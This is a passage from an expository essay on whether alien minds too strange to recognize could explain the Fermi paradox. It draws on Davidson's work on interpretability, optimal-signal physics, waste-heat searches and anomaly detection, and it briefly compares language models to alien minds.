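These arguments need not apply to abilities produced by natural selection. Electric fish produce and sense electric fields without knowing any equations, and perhaps something elsewhere has evolved a radio organ. Minsky would not call that intelligence, for the same reason that coral doesn't qualify.

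The reply about radio doesn't apply to minds that build no radios. Such minds could be common, and their mathematics could be arbitrarily different from ours. Our failure to hear from them would still be a failure of detection, and they would usually fail to detect us too, so they would rarely supply the aliens' half of mutual non-recognition. A listener with no whole numbers would see nothing special in pulses that counted off the primes, but picking up those pulses takes a receiver, which has to be tuned just as a transmitter does. Beings whose mathematics was too strange for them to recognize our greeting would therefore usually be unable to receive it. The exceptions would be beings with a natural radio sense, or beings that do without instruments altogether, as the ocean of Solaris does when it steers its planet.

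### Davidson on languages nobody could interpret

Minsky's imaginary critic also asks how we can be sure that storms and streams are not intelligent in some other way. Minsky answers that if nobody can say how their intelligence is similar to ours, it makes no sense to use the same word. The American philosopher Donald Davidson had made a similar argument about language in his 1974 paper "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme".

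Davidson's target was the idea that different peoples or periods see the world through concepts so different that neither could express the other's. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To have a set of concepts is to have a language, or one of a group of languages that translate into each other.
2. Two sets of concepts are therefore completely different only if nothing in one language can be translated into the other.
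3. Nobody can compare the two from a neutral position, because nobody can put aside their own language and go on thinking.
4. We have to judge from inside our own language, then, and our grounds for calling some activity a language lie in being able to interpret it. Anything that showed it to be wholly uninterpretable would equally show that it was not a language.

Davidson was not happy with the last step of this short version, because it comes close to making translatability part of the definition of a language, and he wanted to reach it as a conclusion. His longer argument is that we can't work out what speakers mean unless we assume that most of what they believe is true by our own standards, so any speakers we can interpret will share a great deal with us. In 1999, replying to a critic, Davidson admitted that his original argument for the translatability principle was confused and abandoned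 it, but he kept the principle.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes* summarizes the conclusion this way: nobody could be in a position to *judge* that others had concepts radically different from their own. This limits what we could be entitled to say, but leaves open whether minds with wholly foreign concepts exist.

Thomas Nagel, another American philosopher, pressed this difference in 1986. He imagined people whose mental age never rises above nine. Much of what we understand would always be beyond them, and if one of them argued that nothing exists except what they can conceive, he would be wrong. We might be in the same position relative to somebody else. A short essay called *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist* replies that Davidson can accept most of this. A child may know every word in a sentence and still not grasp the truth it states. Similarly,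 our language might be able to state every truth, including some we are not clever enough to understand.

Davidson's argument doesn't refute the "too alien" answer, but it limits what its defenders can show. They can say that uninterpretable minds may exist, but they can never identify one, because evidence that something is uninterpretable also counts against its being a mind. The claim that the Galaxy is full of such minds is much stronger than the claim that they are possible.

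The argument also has gaps, since it concerns language, and an alien might be intelligent without having one. It also depends on the interpreter having a fair chance of success. Davidson's interpreter lives among the speakers and can see what they are looking at when they talk, much as Shanahan's diver can watch the octopus. Nobody can do that with a signal from another star. Failing to interpret such a signal would give us no reason to deny that it was language or to think its senders especially strange.

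### Artificial minds and alien visitors

Several of these writers treat AI as a nearby example of something that is unlike an animal and may or may not have a mind. Shanahan calls language models, the programs behind chatbots, exotic despite their human-like behaviour. People learn to speak by dealing with other people in a world they share, but a language model learns by predicting the next word in an immense body of text. He also points out that an operator could pause a model between two words for any length of time without changing its output. A child whose brain was paused halfway through catching a ball, by contrast, would drop it. Shanahan places language models at the very edge of the void, further out than the octopus in everything but language.

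Language models are made very differently from us, but they talk much like us because they learned from human writing, so the resemblance is not evidence for convergence. If separately built models turn out to represent the world in similar ways, the same doubt applies, since they have learned from much the same material, which aliens have not read.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the space of possible minds is so large that we should not expect a mind to have human motives just because it is intelligent. One of his examples is the old pulp-magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature that evolved separately would share the artist's tastes. He is surely right that it wouldn't. But strange motives alone wouldn't keep us from noticing a mind. On Minsky's argument, a creature that wanted nothing we want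 would still have to manage materials and time to get what it wanted, and we might well notice it doing so.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI Mimics and AI Children*, writes that if aliens land and speak to us, we will know that they are conscious, even if they have seven limbs and think with pods of gas. On Copernican grounds, he argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if, of all the beings in the universe that behave intelligently, only humans were conscious. This reasoning does not extend to a machine that people have built to imitate the outward signs of consciousness, because the imitation already explains the signs. On this view, an alien's behaviour matters far more than what it is made of. The test therefore works for aliens who land and speak to us, but it would miss any whose behaviour did not strike us as intelligent.

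## Would unrecognized minds leave the sky looking empty?

Aliens whose behaviour does not strike us as intelligent may still send signals, use energy and travel. If they do, our telescopes should pick up traces of them, and the "too alien" answer works only if we mistake all of those traces for natural phenomena. Signals are the most favourable case for this answer, because a perfectly efficient message would look natural to anyone who didn't know the code.

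### Messages that look like starlight

The proof comes from Lachmann, Newman and Moore (1999), in *The Physical Limits of Communication*. They begin with a measure of information that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s. If a sender picks message $i$ with probability $p_i$, the average information per message is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

When there are two possible messages, each carries an average of 1 bit of information if both are equally likely, but only 0.47 bits if one of them is sent nine times in ten. A listener learns less from a message that is easier to guess. An efficient sender therefore removes whatever the listener could guess, such as the "u" after a "q" in English, and what remains has no more pattern than a series of coin tosses.

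For a message made of light or radio waves, the argument continues like this:

1. Imagine light trapped in a long tube with perfectly reflecting walls. Each possible arrangement of the light stands for one message, and the sender has a fixed average amount of energy to spend per message.
2. The sender wants to use the arrangements in whatever proportions make $S$ as large as possible for that energy. Entropy in the physics of heat has the same formula, so physicists already know the solution. The light must be distributed as it would be in an oven at a steady temperature $T$, which depends on the energy budget.
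3. Open one end of the tube, and the light flies off to the receiver with the whole message in it. Its intensity at photon energy $\varepsilon$ (with $T$ in units of energy) is proportional to

$$\frac{\varepsilon^3}{e^{\varepsilon/T}-1}$$

which is the spectrum of a black body, an ideal object that glows only because it is hot.

4. No other signal from a transmitter of that size can carry more for the same energy. If one could, we could run it backwards in time, trap it in the tube, and have more information in there than step 2 allows.

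Most stars are roughly black bodies, so a listener who didn't know the code might mistake the message for starlight. Searching it for patterns would not help, because a message that used all of its capacity would have none.

The most efficient signal looks like ordinary black-body radiation only if the sender aims at a receiver of known position and size, and the receiver measures the direction of each photon as well as its energy and timing. This matters for SETI because a broadcast to whoever may be listening has a different most efficient spectrum, proportional to $\varepsilon/(e^{\varepsilon/T}-1)$. A black body would have this spectrum in a world with one dimension of space, and Lachmann and colleagues note that it is easy to tell from the ordinary kind. The camouflage therefore suits private conversations between parties who have already found each other. Lachmann and colleagues call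 their argument a thought experiment and do not show how anyone could build such a transmitter.

Hippke and Forgan (2017), in *Interstellar Communication. III. Optimal Frequency to Maximize Data Rate*, doubt that even the private conversation would stay hidden. Real stars are poor black bodies because the elements in their outer layers absorb particular colours. Among the spectra of 789,593 stars, astronomers found only 17 that matched a perfect black body to within about one per cent, and those are probably young white dwarfs. If a closer look at one of them showed no absorption lines, Hippke and Forgan would make it a prime target for SETI. Interstellar gas also absorbs ultraviolet light near 91 nanometres, so an efficient sender would leave out those wavelengths, creating a gap in the spectrum with suspiciously sharp edges.

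The scheme also has very little benefit in practice. The number of bits per photon grows only with the logarithm of the number of colour and time slots a photon can fall into, and a laser of almost a single colour can use ten billion slots by timing its pulses. Spreading the light over the whole spectrum helps only if the receiver collects far more than ten billion photons a second, which is about how many a square metre on Earth receives from the nearest stars. A transmitter bright enough to benefit from the scheme would therefore be one of the more prominent lights in the sky.

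Webb complains that the scenario of old civilizations talking in perfect code is untestable. Hippke and Forgan have partly answered him, because astronomers can look for flawless black bodies and sharp-edged gaps. The idea that the aliens have lost interest in newcomers remains untestable, but it has nothing to do with recognition.

Astronomers could recognize more ordinary transmissions as artificial without knowing anything about the sender's mathematics or motives. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, explains that a small transmitter beside a star can outshine it only by packing its photons into a very narrow range of frequencies or a very short time. Natural sources cannot do the first because the atoms in a gas move about, which spreads out any frequency they emit. They cannot do the second because a natural source bright enough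 to see from another star is so large that light needs a noticeable time to cross it, so it cannot flash for only a billionth of a second. Wright allows an exception for jets of matter that point at us and move at nearly the speed of light.

Our instruments could still miss such a signal. Hippke and Forgan calculate that a detector at Harvard, which needs 100 photons per square metre within five billionths of a second, could miss a stream of very fast pulses almost half as bright as Alpha Centauri A, one of the nearest stars. But that would be a failure to detect the signal, and a faster detector would fix it.

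### The cosmic gorilla

The sky may look empty because the people searching it miss what is there. In 2018 Gabriel de la Torre and Manuel García, of the University of Cádiz, published an experiment modelled on a famous one from the 1990s, in which about half the viewers counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. According to *A cosmic gorilla effect could blind the detection of aliens* (2018), 137 people had to tell aerial photographs of artificial structures, such as roads and buildings, from photographs of mountains and rivers. One picture also contained a small figure in a gorilla suit. Pappas, in *Why We Might Miss Extraterrestrial Life*, reports that only 45 of the 137 (32.8 per cent) noticed it. People whose questionnaire answers marked them as intuitive thinkers noticed the figure more often than methodical thinkers did.

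This is good evidence that people absorbed in a task overlook things unrelated to it, but it is weak evidence about SETI. Everyone knows what a gorilla looks like, and the participants would presumably have found it at once if told to look for it, so it was hardly too strange to recognize. Astronomers can also keep their data and let others re-examine it with different questions. If ten people with the same success rate had examined the picture independently, the chance that all ten missed the gorilla would have been under 2 per cent.

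De la Torre and García also suggest that aliens might communicate through dark matter, the material astronomers detect only through its gravity, or consist of it. Seth Shostak, the senior astronomer at the SETI Institute, grants that preconceptions may be making us miss clues, but objects that the idea includes no plan for finding anything. He adds that dark matter gives off no significant heat, whereas any complex organism or machine would, and that it filled the universe long before intelligence is likely to have evolved.

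### The uniformity objection

The argument about ten observers of one gorilla also applies to one observer of many civilizations. Webb objects that any answer based on alien motives has to be true of every civilization, and of every group within each civilization that could act on its own. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), Jason Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the claim that the Galaxy is full of aliens and none of them settles nearby stars. An answer based on failed recognition faces the same objection, because it also has to hold for every civilization and every such group.

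Suppose that there are $N$ civilizations whose traces we could detect, and that we have an independent chance $p$ of recognizing each of them. The chance that we miss them all is

$$(1-p)^N$$

If there are 1,000 civilizations and we have a 1 per cent chance of recognizing each one, the chance of silence is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004 per cent. For an even chance of silence, $p$, the chance of recognizing each one, has to be about 0.07 per cent. With $N$ civilizations it has to be about $0.69/N$, so each civilization has to be harder to recognize if there are more of them.

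$N$ could be very large if traces outlast their makers. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, sets all the factors of the Drake equation except $L$ to one, so that a new technological species arises every year. About ten billion of them would then have arisen over the history of the Galaxy, however briefly each survived. If all ten billion had left traces that we could detect, an even chance of silence would require us to recognize fewer than one in 14 billion. (Crawford himself concludes that such optimistic values are wrong.)

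A defender of the "too alien" answer can reply that these chances are not independent. If the limit lies in us, as in Rakić's proposal, one defect of the human mind could hide every civilization. If there is a 30 per cent chance that humans can't recognize any alien mind, the chance of silence is at least 30 per cent, however many civilizations exist.

This is a sound reply to the arithmetic, but it asks a lot of the defect, which has to cover a thousand kinds of mind that may differ from one another as much as they differ from us. It also has to defeat tests like Wright's, which depend on the behaviour of gas and light and hardly at all on human insight into minds. And it accounts for only half of mutual non-recognition. Whether aliens recognize *us* depends on their limits, and a thousand species would need a thousand such defects. (Most of them would be too far away to have received any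 human broadcast yet. That would excuse them, but because of the distance and not because they are strange.)

The defender might instead accept independence and say that $p$ is tiny because minds like ours are a minute share of all minds. But if minds vary so enormously, it may seem that a few of them must happen to resemble ours.

That depends on how many kinds of mind there are relative to the number of civilizations. Suppose that all kinds are equally common and that we can recognize only one. With 100 kinds, the chance that 1,000 civilizations include none of that kind is again 0.004 per cent. With a million kinds, it is 99.9 per cent. A moderately varied Galaxy is therefore more likely to contain somebody recognizable than one in which all aliens are strange in the same way, but as variety increases further, the chance falls back towards zero.

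Nobody knows $K$, and our own existence doesn't help us estimate it, because any species that asks the question will find that its own kind exists. But the kinds are unlikely to be equally common. If Minsky is even partly right about convergence, the ones that build things will tend to share some concepts with us. We could also recognize minds that are mostly unlike ours, since a single narrowband radio signal would be enough.

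### Heat

Some traces, such as waste heat, do not depend on shared concepts. Because using energy does not destroy it, a city, a computer or a thinking ocean that lives on starlight eventually turns nearly all of it into heat, however it thinks. It has to shed that heat as fast as it takes in energy, or it grows hotter. It could store some energy or beam it away, but storage is limited.

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for structures around other stars by their waste heat. If a shell of radius $R$ catches all the light of a star of luminosity $L$, its outer surface settles at the temperature $T$ for which

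$$L = 4\pi R^2 \sigma T^4$$

where $\sigma$ is a constant of nature. A shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance would reach about 390 kelvin, a little hotter than boiling water, and would glow in the infrared. Builders who wanted a colder one could make it bigger, and at four times the distance the temperature would halve. But the total heat leaving it would be the same.

A society that did this to every star in its galaxy would dim the galaxy's visible light and brighten its infrared. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (Lacki, 2016) reports that the Ĝ survey looked for this pattern in about 100,000 galaxies observed by the infrared satellite WISE and found no cases. The survey rules out that any galaxy in its sample turns 85 per cent of its starlight into infrared of the expected kind, and it sets weaker limits on galaxies that turn a half or a quarter.

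Searching only for shells warm enough to live on may be too narrow, so Lacki also considered a galaxy wrapped in artificial dust that captures the starlight and is barely warmer than the 2.7-kelvin background radiation of space. This would use the starlight about as efficiently as physics permits, and the galaxy would be a bright source of microwaves. Lacki checked a catalogue from Planck, the satellite that mapped the microwave sky, and found no source with the right spectrum. The search covered about 3 million galaxies, which contain an estimated 300 quadrillion rocky planets. From this and other null results, he concludes that societies on this scale practically do not exist in the observable universe.

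These searches provide strong evidence against strange minds that use enormous amounts of energy. They can't rule out a civilization that uses the light of a single star, which would be lost among the billions of others in its galaxy. Astronomers could also detect a civilization's heat without recognizing it as artificial. Natural dust absorbs about half of the visible and ultraviolet starlight in galaxies and glows at around 20 kelvin, and astronomers distinguish technology from dust by the temperatures they expect technology to have. An alien project that ran at 20 kelvin would be much harder to identify.

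### Settlement and debris

The nearest place to look for traces is the Solar System. A ship at a tenth of the speed of light would take about a million years to cross the Galaxy. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of the observable traces that technology might leave, calculates that a long-lived civilization could have made the crossing 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Crawford doubts that unrecognized aliens explain the Fermi paradox partly for this reason. He thinks that if anyone had colonized the planets here long ago, we could hardly have missed it, and that if they had taken over the Earth, we would not be here.

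If aliens and humans can't recognize each other's minds, it is harder to explain why Earth has been left alone for so long. Aliens who saw no mind here, and perhaps no life, would lack the zoo hypothesis's reason for sparing Earth, and would see it as just another convenient source of rock and metal.

Wright and colleagues see a gap in this argument, because supposing that none of those who happened to come here chose to stay requires much less uniformity. They point out that most animals on Earth have probably never seen a human. Vidal and colleagues add that people have barely begun to search for old probes and other leftovers.

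Aliens could leave traces in our solar system without ever visiting it. Mining asteroids or building in space produces debris, and light from the aliens' star would push the smallest specks into interstellar space. Crawford proposes searching the Moon's soil for such specks, a thousandth of a millimetre across and made of unusual alloys. Even aliens who wanted to hide might be unable to stop this debris from drifting here.

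### If the activity is small, or looks natural

The "too alien" answer can still hold if alien activity is modest. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) describes civilizations that live sustainably, never expand and find all they need on their own planet, and so remain invisible to us. *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) gives a reason why every civilization might be quiet. If conspicuous species tend to be destroyed, for instance in wars with their rivals, natural selection across the Galaxy will leave mostly inconspicuous ones, even if none of them decides to hide. This answers the uniformity objection because the same pressure acts on every species.

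Aliens who kept quiet and stayed at home would be hard to detect even if they were just like us, so strange minds aren't needed to explain an empty-looking sky. Even missed signals would be poor evidence of a crowded Galaxy. EPFL's *If alien signals reached Earth, why haven't we seen them?*, on a 2026 paper by Claudio Grimaldi, reports that if technological aliens have contacted Earth unnoticed, they are more likely to be rare, distant or long-lasting than nearby and frequent.

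The alternative is that the activity is large but looks natural. Crawford quotes a passage from Lem's *Fiasco* in which astronomers count every source as natural unless it is plainly artificial, and have so many theories that they can explain any emission without aliens. He agrees that some accepted explanations may deserve another look, but he expects many alien activities to be immediately obvious and some aliens to want us to find them. If aliens disguise their work on purpose, they know or suspect that somebody is watching, and the answer becomes the zoo hypothesis. If the resemblance is accidental, it has to be remarkably thorough, as in Lem's "The New Cosmogony", where the laws of physics themselves are the artefact, and then no observation counts against the answer.

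### Searching without a picture of the sender

Astronomers can reduce the risk by looking for anomalies instead of things a human engineer would build. Vidal and colleagues argue that a search that assumes nothing about the sender amounts to a search for anomalies. They warn against both crediting aliens with everything unexplained and always insisting on a natural cause. So far, the evidence has favoured natural causes. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev suspected that two strong radio sources were artificial, but they turned out to be quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies. The discoverers of pulsars, which are spinning dead stars, also thought of aliens at first, and held back the news until they had a physical explanation.

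Identifying an anomalous signal requires some measure of structure. Shannon entropy, $S$, is the obvious measure, but it doesn't single out messages, because it is low for a pulsar's regular ticks and highest for pure noise. Better measures are based on how symbols depend on one another. If knowing the last few symbols makes the next one easier to guess, the signal has something like a grammar.

Another approach uses algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that can reproduce a string of symbols. Random strings have no program much shorter than themselves, while a million digits of pi need only a few lines. No general method can find the shortest program, so researchers use approximations. Vidal and colleagues describe a test of the idea by Zenil and colleagues (2025) on the Arecibo message, which astronomers beamed into space in 1974. Its 1,679 binary digits form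 a crude picture when laid out in 73 rows of 23. Without using any prior knowledge of the message, Zenil and colleagues estimated its complexity for different layouts. The complexity dipped at the correct ones, because a picture laid out properly has regularities that a scrambled one lacks, and this allowed them to recover the message's two-dimensional form.

That is recognition without understanding, which is all the Fermi paradox requires. But the Arecibo message was an easy case, because the people who designed it wanted strangers to decode it and left plenty of regularity in it. A message coded as efficiently as Lachmann and colleagues imagine would produce no dips at all. Such methods also depend on assumptions, because an anomaly is a departure from what someone considers normal, and software trained on examples from Earth may learn to find only what resembles them.

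Measures of this kind also work on light that nobody sent as a message. Vidal and colleagues cite research on how the light that planets reflect varies over time. Earth's light is more complex than that of Jupiter or Mars, and simulated Earths with fewer surface and atmospheric features score lower than the real one. An alien astronomer could make the same measurement and single out our planet without knowing what a city or an equation is. But the complexity comes mainly from clouds, seas and continents, so the astronomer might still have no idea that anyone lived here.
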